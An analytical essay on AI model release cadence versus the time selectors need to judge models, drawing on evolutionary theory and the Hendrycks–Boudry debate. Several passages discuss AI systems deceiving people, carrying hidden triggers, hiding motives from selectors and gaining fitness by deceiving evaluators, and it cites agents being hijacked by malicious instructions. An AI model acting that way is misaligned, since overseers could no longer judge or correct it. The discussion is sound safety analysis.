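# When AI models are replaced faster than users, evaluators and regulators can judge them

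## Who selects AI models, and how fast models are replaced

Companies that develop large AI models release new versions every few weeks or months and eventually shut down the old ones. Which versions last, and which ones later versions resemble, depends on choices made by users, developers, outside testers and governments. These groups need time to find out what a model is like, and the next model may arrive before they have finished.

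DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a model named V3.1 on 21 August 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested it alongside two older DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September, reported that agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) running on the most secure of the three DeepSeek models were on average 12 times more likely than those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to derail them. DeepSeek (2025) had released a successor, V3.2-Exp, on 29 September, so V3.1 was no longer its newest model when the evaluation came out.

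A one-day delay does little harm, and much of what CAISI found may also hold for V3.2-Exp. Longer delays raise harder questions about selection. Selection is a change in the make-up of a population of models that happens because people keep or copy models with some traits more than models with others. If the verdict on a model arrives after the model has been replaced, does it still affect which models people keep or copy? Which traits can it make more or less common? And what do people end up favouring when they choose using only the evidence available in time?

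### What a release is, and what a successor inherits

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training and then freezes. The developer releases a model by making one such set available to outsiders under a separate name. It may run the model on machines it controls and let outsiders use it through an app or through an interface for their own software (an API). It may also publish the weights, which lets anyone with enough hardware keep a copy permanently. DeepSeek did both with V3.2-Exp. Developers also test variants that they never release, so some selection happens before the public sees a model.

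A developer can make a successor by training a new base model, which means repeating the long and expensive stage in which a model learns to predict text from scratch. Or it can train the old model further, which is usually cheaper and quicker. Outsiders can't tell from a version number which of these the developer did.

Whether a new model comes from further training of its predecessor or is a new base model affects how far judgments of the old model still apply. A model that comes from further training starts with its predecessor's weights, and so keeps its predecessor's knowledge and habits, including faults, except where the extra training changes them. A new base model inherits no weights, so any resemblance to the old model comes from data, methods or tests that the developer reused. Faults that came from reused data may therefore be more likely to return than faults that arose by accident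 in one training run.

V3.2-Exp is a very clear example of inheritance. DeepSeek built it on V3.1-Terminus, a revision of V3.1, and changed mainly the attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates each piece of a text to the others) to reduce the computation needed for long texts. DeepSeek matched the rest of the training set-up to isolate the effect of that change. Both models scored 85.0 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. The score went from 80.7 to 79.9 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 21.7 to 19.8 on Humanity's Last Exam. Someone who knew how capable the old model was would have known roughly how capable the new one was. CAISI's security findings can't be carried over as confidently, because equal scores on knowledge tests are weak evidence of equal resistance to hijacking. Anyone concerned about hijacking would want to run the attacks again.

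The number of releases can overstate the number of base models, because several releases can share one. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, sells Claude Fable 5 and, to a restricted set of customers, Claude Mythos 5. The news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic has said the two share a base model.

### Four kinds of selector

A selector is anyone whose choices affect which models people use, copy, build on, restrict or withdraw. The four kinds of selector have very unequal power.

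Users decide which models to adopt, keep or drop, and some of these users are companies that choose for thousands of others. GitHub (2026), which offers models from several developers in its programming assistant Copilot, announced on 31 July that it would drop Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on 1 September. Programmers who preferred either model in Copilot had a month to get used to another.

Developers have the most direct control because they decide which variant to release, which model to build the next one on and when to switch a model off. In *Model deprecations*, its list of current and retired models, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model and says it retires models because new releases need computing capacity. That reason would apply equally to excellent and poor models, so it is not obvious that replacing a model counts as selection. If a developer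 publishes a model's weights, other developers can also build on them and continue to develop the model's descendants after the original developer stops.

Evaluators such as CAISI test models and report what they find. METR, an American non-profit, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of them can take a model off the market, and their reports matter only to the extent that someone with more power acts on them.

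Regulators can attach conditions to a model's use, bar it from certain purposes or order its withdrawal. CAISI is part of a government department but is not a regulator in this sense. In its report, it warned application developers and consumers about DeepSeek's models and left them to decide whether to use them.

One organisation can play several of these roles. Anthropic tests its own models before it sells them, and GitHub is both a customer of Anthropic and a gatekeeper for its own customers.

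### Putting a number on the delay

The *release interval* is the time between a model's release and the release of its successor in the same line. The *response time* is the time from a model's release until a selector has observed the model, judged it and acted on the judgement. All three steps count. A test result that nobody has acted on yet has not selected anything. Dividing one by the other gives the *lag ratio*:

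lag ratio = (time to observe + time to judge + time to act) ÷ release interval

Above 1, the successor arrives before the selector has acted.

Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether model A is good enough to draft discharge letters. It spends six weeks collecting drafts, four weeks having doctors check them and two weeks changing its contracts, twelve weeks in all. The developer releases a new model every eight weeks. The lag ratio is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5, and model B has been on sale for four weeks when the hospital group acts.

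Whether the hospital's evaluation of A is still useful depends on the *overlap*, the period in which a model and its successor are both available. If the developer switched A off on the day it launched B, the hospital has evaluated a model it can no longer buy. If A stays on sale for another year, the hospital can keep A and rely on its evaluation, though it doesn't yet know whether B is better or worse.

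The ratio also leaves out how many models the hospital can test at once. If it has enough doctors to start a new trial on every release day, each trial will end four weeks after the next model's release, and that delay won't grow. If it can run only one trial at a time, it finishes testing A in week 12, then tests B until week 24, when the developer releases D.

The overlap between an old model and its successor varies widely, even for a single model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and plans to retire its predecessor, Opus 4.5, from its own API on 22 January 2027, an overlap of 351 days. Copilot users lost Opus 4.5 almost five months before that date. On 3 December 2026, customers of Anthropic's API could still choose between six Opus models, from 4.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek kept V3.1-Terminus on a temporary API for only 16 days after launching V3.2-Exp, so that people could compare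 the two. But V3.1 is an open-weight model, so people who run it on their own machines can keep using it indefinitely. A model described as "replaced" has often only been followed by a newer one, and it becomes unavailable later, at different times for different users.

### How fast one line moves

Anthropic's Opus models are a convenient example because they come out often and their release dates are easy to check. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) is dated 24 November 2025. Epoch AI's table of models lists Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Opus 4.8 on 28 May. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026), which names Opus 4.8 as the predecessor, is dated 24 July, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is dated 22 September. Five new versions therefore followed Opus 4.5 within 302 days, an average of one every 60 days.

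Anthropic's other lines move at other speeds. The table sets them beside Opus, with the lag ratio that the invented hospital and its twelve weeks would have against each. (Where no announcement or Epoch entry gives the release date, the date comes from Anthropic's list, whose earliest possible retirement date for a current model normally falls exactly one year after its release.)

| Line | Models counted | Days between releases | Average | Ratio for a 12-week response |
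|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 4.5 to 5.5 | 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 | 60 | 1.4 |
| Fable | 5 to 5.2 | 84, 69 | 77 | 1.1 |
| Sonnet | 4.5 to 5.5 | 141, 133, 90 | 121 | 0.7 |
| Haiku | 4.5 to 5.5 | 357 | 357 | 0.2 |

The same hospital would be comfortably early with Haiku, Anthropic's small and cheap line, and late with Opus.

The 60-day average describes only the period since late 2025. Earlier Opus releases were further apart. Nearly fifteen months passed between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4, 75 days between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and 111 days between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Counting from Claude 3 Opus, the average is 117 days, about twice as long. The intervals since late 2025 are also not clearly getting shorter. Anthropic's list of 3 December shows no Opus model after 5.5, so the current interval had already reached 72 days and was about to equal the longest in that period.

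The release interval also depends on whether different model lines are counted together. *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months* (Constantin, 2026) counts them together, and the dates support that count: Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Fable 5 on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Opus 5 on 24 July, an average of one release every 19 days. But Fable 5 did not replace Opus 4.8 the way Opus 5 did. When Fable 5.2 came out in November, Anthropic still recommended Opus 5.5 for everyday coding and office work, according to *Anthropic just launched its most powerful Claude ahead of its IPO* (Tom's Guide). For someone deciding whether to keep the Opus model they already use, 60 days is the more useful figure.

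### How fast the lead changes hands

People also quote how long the top-scoring model keeps its lead as a measure of the pace of AI, a figure easily mistaken for the time between releases. Epoch AI calculated this from scores on its index. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and from then until June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. The longest lead after GPT-4's was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

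Seven weeks and 60 days measure different things, because the lead can change often even when each company rarely replaces its models. If seven companies each released one model a year, evenly spaced, and each model beat all the earlier ones, the lead would change about every seven and a half weeks. The Opus line comes close to the reverse case, since Anthropic replaced its models about every two months while other companies led the index. On Epoch AI's scores, Opus 4.5, 4.7 and 4.8 each came out behind a rival that was already on sale, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.3 points below GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released on the same day.

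Epoch AI's count is also sensitive to tiny differences, because it treats any increase in the estimated score as a change of lead. Fable 5 does not count as a leader because it scores 161.00 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.29, although the uncertainty range around each score is more than ten points wide. A slight revision of the index could make Fable 5 a leader. Epoch AI says that several stays at the top would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that part of the contrast with today comes from how far ahead GPT-4 was when it appeared, and that later jumps have come faster but been smaller.

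The turnover continued after June. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. That index is a separate scorecard with its own tests, so this change cannot simply be added to Epoch AI's 17.

The figure that matters depends on who is selecting the model. For a company that wants the best model available from any developer, it is how often the top model changes. The interval between releases in a single model line matters to companies that have built their software around that line and to evaluators trying to keep their results on it current.

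### One model, many ratios

The lag ratio varies even within a single model, because some traits take much longer to judge than others. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and published its findings on release day. Outsiders therefore had a preliminary judgement that day on whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. But METR did not try to assess whether Opus 5.5 had particular alignment properties (roughly, whether it reliably does what its developers and users intend).

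METR also publishes a running list of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. On 13 August 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still listed Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a time horizon. Opus 4.7 had been out for 119 days, and its successor had arrived after 42, so the ratio of the wait for this measurement to the gap between releases had passed 2.8 and was still rising. METR says that measuring a model takes one to two weeks or more and that it skips some releases because its capacity is limited, so the delay doesn't prove that the measurement takes four months. But someone waiting for the number can't tell whether METR has skipped the model or is still measuring it.

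Epoch AI did give Opus 4.7 an index score. But a new model's place on an index is easier to learn than how well it does someone's actual job, and a high place may not mean that it does the job well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

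Lag ratios vary even more between selectors. If a model line is updated every 60 days, a programmer who decides in a week has a lag ratio of about 0.1. A rule that takes two years to draft, pass and enforce has a ratio of about 12, so if that pace holds, the model that prompted the rule will have about a dozen successors by then.

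## When replacing a model counts as selection

If a company retires models to free computing capacity, as Anthropic says it does, the models in use could change completely even if nobody preferred one model's traits to another's. Biologists have worked out the conditions such turnover must meet to count as selection, and these apply to more than living things.

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ in their traits (variation). Individuals with different traits must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). The philosophers Boudry and Friederich add in *The Selfish Machine?* that each condition is necessary and the three together are sufficient, and that a population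 can meet them to a greater or lesser degree.

AI models clearly vary, and they meet the heredity condition fairly easily. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, calls this condition retention and requires only that each version resemble the one before. Even a new base model meets it if its developer reused an architecture, a dataset or a training environment.

Of the conditions for selection, differential fitness is the one that replacing models may not meet. A model's fitness can mean how much people keep using it or how many later models developers build on it. If a company retires every model after a year, all its models last equally long, so they can differ in fitness only by how many people use them during that year or by which ones the developer builds on.

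### What the Price equation separates

In the early 1970s the geneticist George Price published an equation that splits any change in the average of a trait into two parts. One part comes from some variants doing better than others, and the other from offspring differing from their parents. In words, the change in the average equals the covariance of the trait with relative fitness, plus the average change between parent and offspring. In symbols:

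Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E[w(z′ − z)]

Here z is a variant's value for the trait, such as the percentage of its answers that contain a serious error. The average, z̄, weights each variant by its share of use, and Δz̄ is the change in that average. Relative fitness, w, is a variant's share after people have chosen, divided by its share before. The trait's value in whatever replaces the variant is z′. The covariance is negative when variants with high error rates tend to lose share. The symbol E means an average weighted by the original shares.

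Harris (2026) derives the equation in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* and calls its parts the selection term and the mutation term. Developers change models deliberately, so "transmission term" is a better name here than "mutation term". "Covariance term" is safer than "selection term" because a covariance can arise by luck rather than selection.

Suppose model A has a fault rate of 2%, model B has a fault rate of 10%, and each has half of all use. The average fault rate is then 6%. Users learn the fault rates, and A's share rises to 75% while B's falls to 25%. A's relative fitness is 1.5 and B's is 0.5. A is 4 points below the average fault rate and 0.5 above the average fitness, and B is the reverse. The product of the two deviations is −2 for each model, so the covariance is −2. Neither model has changed, so the transmission term is zero. The average fault rate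 falls from 6% to 4%, entirely by selection.

The table shows this case and four others, in percentage points. The provider replaces both A and B with a successor, Model C, and moves all their users to it.

| What happens | Covariance term | Transmission term | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users learn the fault rates and shift to 75% and 25% | −2 | 0 | 4% |
| Users can't tell A from B, and the shares stay equal | 0 | 0 | 6% |
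| Users can't tell, and the provider replaces both with C, fault rate 3% | 0 | −3 | 3% |
| Users can't tell, and the provider replaces both with C, fault rate 8% | 0 | +2 | 8% |
| Users shift to 75% and 25%, then the provider replaces both with C, fault rate 3% | −2 | −1 | 3% |

Suppose half of users have model A, which has a 2% fault rate, and the other half have model B, which has a 10% fault rate. If model C replaces both and has a 3% fault rate, the average falls from 6% to 3%, although users selected nothing. They would also have had no say if C had been worse. A fall in the average fault rate is therefore no evidence that users are weeding out faulty models.

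The last row shows that careful users can fail to improve AI. These users chose well, but after the replacement the average is the same as if they had chosen at random. Their choice protected them only while A and B were on sale. To have a lasting effect, it would have had to influence what C was like, for example by leading the provider to build C on A.

Selection may still have happened inside the company. If the developer had three candidates for C, with fault rates of 3%, 5% and 7%, and released the first because it had the lowest rate, it selected among them and got a model with a fault rate 2 points below the candidates' average. The developer could do this only if it knew the fault rates by release day, so its own testers would have had to judge the candidates in time.

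The split also depends on what counts as a parent. In the table, C replaces both A and B because it inherited the users of both. Suppose the developer made C by training A further, and we count descent by weights instead of users. C then descends only from A, so the covariance term is −4 and the transmission term is +1. The total is still −3. Both splits are correct, but the first describes what users did and the second describes what the developer did. Even the −4 doesn't prove that the developer chose A for its low fault rate, because A may just have been cheaper to train further.

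### One successor at a time

Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, asks what happens when AI programs design their own successors while humans decide how much computing each program's descendants get. He treats that allotment as the program's fitness. He represents all possible designs as a tree in which a line of descent never returns to an earlier program.

The simplest such tree has no branches: each program has one successor, which has one successor, and so on. Harris points out that fitness along this line can take any values, including a sequence that shrinks to zero, so it can also rise without limit. Only one variant exists at any time, so the covariance term in the Price equation is zero and the transmission term accounts for the entire change. Selection neither raises fitness nor stops it from falling. This holds whoever designs the successors, so it also applies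 to a human-run company that sells one model at a time to customers who can't leave. The company's models may get steadily better, but only because its engineers improve them.

With branches, Harris can prove that average fitness converges on the highest reachable value if reachable fitness has a ceiling and every program has at least some fixed chance, η (eta), of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. Harris calls the second condition η-locking.

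The rough idea of the proof is to pick a fitness level just below the ceiling. Some program exceeds that level, and its locked copies keep multiplying at its rate forever. Everything else grows more slowly than the locked programs above the level, because programs below it are slower by definition and unlocked programs above it keep losing a fraction η of their offspring to the locked group. So the locked group eventually makes up almost the whole population. The same argument works for any level closer to the ceiling, so average fitness rises to the ceiling.

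Average fitness may not converge if each program has only a fixed chance, η, of producing some offspring at least as fit as itself. Harris calls this weaker condition η-preservation and constructs a population that meets it but whose average fitness swings between two values forever. The condition guarantees only that, in the long run, the geometric mean of average fitness over the generations stays at or above η times the ceiling, which is a tenth of the best reachable value if η is 10%. Locking also fails to guarantee convergence if fitness has no ceiling, because a new program can outgrow all the locked copies while most of its offspring are useless.

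Among real models, an old version that people can still run is the closest thing to a locked copy. DeepSeek's V3.1 comes close because its weights are public, while a model with a retirement date does not, however good it is. The comparison is loose because a locked copy in the proof also keeps receiving computing in proportion to its fitness. Harris's model also leaves out common development practices, such as merging code from different systems, so the theorem should not be read as a forecast. It does show that selection can preserve a gain if the old version keeps competing with the new one, and that otherwise there is no general reason to expect it to.

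Harris also shows why being ahead now is a poor guide to which line will last. He measures a line's long-run success by its lineage exponent, which is the geometric mean of its descendants' average fitness over many generations. Suppose one line multiplies its computing by 1.1 every generation, while another alternately doubles and halves it. Their exponents are 1.1 and 1. After three generations the uneven line is ahead by 2 to about 1.3, and someone who had to choose then would probably have chosen it, but from the eighth generation on it is always behind.

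### Choosing without being able to tell

Even when users can't tell A from B, chance can make the shares unequal. Suppose the market consists of four large buyers, each choosing for thousands of people by tossing a coin. The chance that at least three of them pick A is 5 in 16. If they do, the average fault rate drops to 4% or lower and the covariance is at least as large as it was with informed users, although no buyer knew anything about faults. With 100 buyers, the chance that at least 75 pick A is less than one in a million. *Drift and Statistically Abstractive Explanation* uses moths to make the same point, that the less likely outcome has a better chance of happening in a small population than in a large one. A model market in which a few companies choose for everybody is small in this sense, however many people use the models.

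Biologists call this drift. Philosophers of biology have taken a definition from Beatty and Hodge, developed by Roberta Millstein, that distinguishes drift from selection by how the sampling works. Selection is discriminate sampling, in which physical differences between individuals help cause the differences in their reproductive success, while drift is indiscriminate sampling, in which physical differences play no causal part. When buyers choose by tossing a coin, the result is drift, whatever the covariance. Some philosophers instead define drift as a departure from the success expected from individuals' fitness. The coin-toss case is also drift under that definition, since A and B had equal prospects.

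Market shares won't always show whether one model replaced another through selection. Millstein notes that the same series of changes in frequency can come from indiscriminate sampling or from discriminate sampling in a changing environment. If a model gains share in March and loses it in May, buyers may have been choosing blindly throughout, or they may have wanted low prices in March and accuracy in May. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence of how buyers chose.

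Buyers can usually compare models in some respects but not in others. A distinction that the philosopher Elliott Sober drew in the 1980s fits this situation. His example was a toy in which balls of different sizes and colours fall through a series of sieves. If the smallest balls are all green, only green balls reach the bottom. This is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because their size let them through.

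Suppose users can see that A is faster than B but can't see fault rates, and their preference for speed moves the shares to 75% for A and 25% for B. The average fault rate falls to 4%, just as it did for users who knew about faults. Now suppose that in the next pair of models the fast one has the 10% fault rate and the slow one has 2%. The same preference raises the average from 6% to 8%. Users' choices favor a good trait only as long as it happens to accompany whatever they are selecting for, and every new release can change whether it does.

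The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* cites Darwin's passing remark that selection would not affect variations that are neither useful nor injurious. A model's fault can be very injurious to the people who rely on its answers, but as long as nobody can detect the fault, it doesn't affect the model's chances of being kept, so it is neutral with respect to selection.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree, using several dimensions to separate clear cases from marginal ones. One dimension is how far differences in fitness depend on intrinsic features, which Boudry and Friederich explain as how far success is due to the individual's own characteristics rather than to accident. A model's behaviour is intrinsic to it, but its release date, its place as the default option in an app and its owner's contract with a large customer are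 not. Retirement by date would therefore score close to zero on this dimension.

A product can also move along the dimension during its life. Hendrycks gives the example of Internet Explorer, which Microsoft's monopoly protected for years because some websites required it and users couldn't remove it. Then web pages began to break in it, it got a reputation for being slow and insecure, and people left. Its decline is much better evidence about its quality than its early success.

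While selectors can't yet tell models apart on a trait, they are not selecting for it. The trait may still become more or less common, through drift or because it accompanies something visible, and either could look like good judgment from outside. If better evidence takes longer to arrive than the models last, waiting for it doesn't help, and there will have been no selection for low fault rates at any point, however conscientious the users were.

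### Do more generations mean more selection?

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, and that competition between companies and between armies will decide which systems spread. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to perform better. Systems that deceive people or gain power will have similar advantages. He concludes that, over time, the most influential AIs will be selfish, meaning that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they have any intentions.

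He thinks speed makes the problem worse. In a scenario he labels fictional, he writes that the number of generations matters, not the elapsed time, and that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. Outside the scenario, he claims more modestly that rapid development doesn't undermine retention, because adjacent versions still resemble each other and evolution has only sped up.

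The modest claim seems right, but the stronger one is right only if selection has about as much effect per generation when generations are short as when they are long. That is probably true for some traits. A cheap model saves its buyer money from the first day, and users notice a fast model's speed immediately, so such traits can affect which models spread without anyone having to study them first.

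But other traits need somebody to judge them, and evaluators don't work faster just because developers release models faster. An evaluation team that takes twelve weeks per model and handles one model at a time judges about four models a year. The team can judge every model if developers release four that year, but if they release 24, the other 20 are replaced without any selection for what the team measures. For these traits, the amount of selection depends on the number of judgments, and extra generations add only unexamined change. Faster replacement therefore gives more weight to traits that show immediately, relative to traits that take time to assess.

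Replacing models faster than people can judge them creates a somewhat different problem from the one Hendrycks describes. It would favor selfishness only if selfishness, or a trait that goes with it, gave models an advantage that showed up early. Low price and high speed could become more common without models becoming more selfish.

His browser example also suggests how slow selectors can cope. Browser makers patch their products weekly and make larger changes every year. People who gave up on Internet Explorer because it was slow and insecure had not assessed the latest version within a week of its release, but they didn't need to, because those faults persisted from version to version. They could judge the whole line slowly and switch to Chrome. Users of AI models can do the same if the fault they care about passes from each model to its successor and a rival line exists. How much of a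 late choice carries over depends on how closely successors resemble their predecessors. Animal breeders calculate this carryover with the breeder's equation.

### The domestication reply and what it needs

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's minimal conditions to show that selection applies to AI, but to show that it will make AI selfish, he relies on what happens when selection is blind, with nobody choosing. Dog breeding also satisfies Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or stopping them from breeding. The traits that result depend heavily on who selects, even though that makes no difference to whether the conditions hold.

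Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are domesticated in this sense. People decide which systems to develop, approve and release, with some foresight about the effects. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with slight variations. They say a domesticated system need not be safe, since an army could breed AI for lethality just as people have bred fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that escaped human control and reproduced on their own would be gravely dangerous. But they argue that ordinary development, even under fierce competition, gives no compelling reason to expect selfishness.

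The reply combines control over reproduction with the ability to judge traits before deciding what to keep. Developers plainly have the first over the models they make, but they can have it without the second. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness, hunger for dominance or deceit. That will work only if the signs appear before the developer builds the next model. A breeder can control every mating and still have no influence on a trait that nobody can see. Darwin described this limit in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote for another purpose: "Man can act only on external and visible characters."

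The premise looks fairly strong for capability, since benchmark scores are often available on release day, but weaker for the traits in this dispute. METR's pre-release review of Opus 5.5 did not cover alignment properties, and CAISI published its hijacking results for DeepSeek's V3.1 a day after the release of V3.2-Exp. Two cases can't settle the matter, and both involve outside evaluators. Developers can test earlier and discard variants before release. But a lapse that happens only rarely, or only when a system has unusual freedom, would be hard for anyone to find in a few weeks.

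Boudry and Friederich support their case with aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite competition because passengers, regulators and courts demanded safety. They note that airlines investigate every accident thoroughly, and that security failures revealed after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. Both industries are good examples of domestication, but a judgment about an aircraft or reactor can take years and still matter, because the same types are still running when it arrives. Boudry and Friederich discuss two reasons AI may be harder to regulate, its enormous range of uses and its opacity, but not how quickly models replace one another.

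Their answer on opacity is the best defence of the premise. For most of history, breeders had no idea how inheritance worked at the molecular level, yet they changed plants and animals enormously. They also chose on prediction. Anyone who mates two calm dogs is predicting that the puppies will be calm. By the same reasoning, an AI developer can select a new model before fully evaluating it, as long as the developer knows the model's parents and sees signs that usually accompany the trait it wants. This kind of prediction would have worked very well for the capabilities of DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp.

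This is a strong defence, so a lag ratio above 1 doesn't by itself refute the domestication view. But breeders had to learn which signs predicted good results, and they did so by seeing how earlier litters turned out. Boudry and Friederich mention that crops sometimes became poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated, as often happened with potatoes. A grower who judged the new plants by size and yield could have missed the poison until somebody ate them. The mistake was reversible if the grower had kept some of the old variety. Late verdicts can therefore be good enough for a developer, provided they do arrive, they concern something the current model has inherited, and an older model is still there to go back to. If the developer never checks the signs against outcomes, it still controls which models reproduce, but has no good reason to think it is breeding for the right thing.

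Even if the premise fails, Hendrycks's conclusion doesn't follow. If nobody can judge how obedient models are, they might become more or less obedient by drift, or because obedience is linked to a visible trait such as helpfulness. Selection favors selfishness only if selfishness gives models an advantage. So Boudry and Friederich's narrow thesis, that nobody has made a compelling case for selfish AI arising from the market, still holds. The expectation that humans will weed out bad traits as they appear is harder to defend.

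They consider the objection that an intelligent system might work out how humans are selecting and hide whatever would count against it. They answer that a system which hides its motives in order to survive must already be somewhat selfish, so the objection assumes what it should explain. A Darwinian explanation would also need deception to build up gradually over many generations without the designers responding effectively. Rapid replacement makes it easier to imagine designers failing to respond in time, because they keep getting evidence about models they have already replaced. But a missed response does not by itself make deception grow. Something also has to reward it, as happens in Harris's model when deceiving evaluators adds to a program's fitness.

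### The 2026 exchange

In April 2026, two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, raised the evolutionary worry again in *Evolvable AI*. The paper separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. Boudry replied first in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and then, as he reports in *What Does AI Want?*, in a condensed commentary for the journal that published *Evolvable AI*. Both sides accept that selection with nobody in charge would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close AI development is to it.

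One test case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that improves programs for writing code. It picks a program from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and runs that version on benchmarks. Müller and colleagues see this as edging towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that humans still decide what succeeds, because they chose the benchmarks, which consist of software bugs to fix and coding challenges. He seems right. Selection in this system also keeps pace with new versions, which is unusual, because an automatic test judges each one as it appears and the archive preserves older ones as possible parents. But the test covers only what the benchmarks measure, so new versions appear much faster than usual with their other traits unjudged.

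Müller and colleagues also object that breeders selected animals for traits like fur colour or milk, which don't affect whether humans can control the animals, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which does. Boudry replies that people have bred chess programs for strength for decades without finding them any harder to control. That is true, but the comparison is weak because, as he and Friederich wrote, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, and they expect developers to build systems that have one.

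Nobody is in overall charge of this selection. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all shape which versions spread. Boudry compares this to how people domesticated crops and dogs, through countless separate and often unconscious decisions. He thinks that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one dangerous type. But if most of them rely on the same few scores because nothing else is available in time, they will behave much more like a single breeder.

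According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of their paper, Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be central, "absolute and complete". Boudry also favours measures against self-replicating AI. Such control would keep AI domesticated, but it would not help the people in control decide which systems are worth keeping.

Their remaining objection challenges the premise. They say models already show deceptive behaviour and hidden triggers that survive ordinary safety training, which makes it harder for selectors to tell which systems are safe. Boudry fairly complains that they give no reference for this. He thinks much apparent deception is a model continuing a story in which deception would make sense. When developers see such behaviour, he says, they retrain the model and select against the behaviour in later releases. As evidence that this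 works, he cites models' improving scores on alignment tests over time.

This reply addresses whether the deception is real, but not whether selectors would recognise real deception before the next release. Retraining can remove only behaviour that somebody has noticed. Scores would improve if models were becoming better behaved, but also if developers were keeping the variants that do best on the tests. In Sober's terms, a developer that keeps whatever passes is selecting for passing. How much good behaviour it also gets depends on how closely good behaviour is connected to passing, which the scores alone can't establish.

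## Choosing a successor before the results are in

A developer choosing which model to build on has much the same problem as an animal breeder choosing which animals to breed. Breeders use "accuracy" to mean the correlation between an animal's estimated merit as a parent and its true merit. At 1 the estimates rank the animals perfectly, and at 0 they are useless. Breeders can usually raise accuracy by waiting for more evidence, but the herd doesn't improve while they wait.

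### When an early guess beats a late answer

The Price equation divides up a change that has already happened. The breeder's equation predicts one:

gain per year = i × r × σ ÷ L

- i is the selection intensity, which is how far above average the chosen parents score, in standard deviations. Choosing the best 20% gives an i of 1.40, and choosing the best 5% gives 2.06.
- r is the accuracy.
- σ (sigma) is the spread of true merit, as a standard deviation. It covers only merit that parents pass on, so a cow that gives more milk because of better feed adds nothing to it.
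- L is the generation interval, the average age of the parents when their offspring are born.

Parents who score i standard deviations above average owe part of their score to luck and measurement error, so on average their true merit is only r × i standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by σ converts this to units of the trait, such as kilograms of milk, and dividing by L converts gain per generation to gain per year.

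Suppose i is 2 and σ is 1. A breeder who waits for good evidence has an accuracy of 0.9 and an interval of six years, so the herd improves by 2 × 0.9 ÷ 6 = 0.30 a year. A breeder who chooses early has an accuracy of 0.6 and an interval of two years. This breeder makes more mistakes, but the herd improves by 2 × 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.60 a year, which is twice as fast.

If i and σ are the same for both breeders, they cancel out, and choosing early wins when

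r(early) ÷ r(late) > L(early) ÷ L(late)

Here the early breeder is two thirds as accurate as the one who waits, and the interval is one third as long. The early breeder's accuracy could fall to 0.3 before waiting became equally good.

For an AI developer, L includes the time spent building the successor as well as the time spent judging its parent. If judging takes 12 weeks and building takes 8, L is 20 weeks when the developer waits for the judgement and 8 weeks when it doesn't. Using early signals is then better if they keep more than 40% of the full accuracy. If building takes a year, L is 64 weeks with waiting and 52 without, so early signals have to keep more than 81%. The case for using early signals is therefore strong when the developer makes successors by quick further training, and much weaker when each successor is a new base model that is slow and expensive to build.

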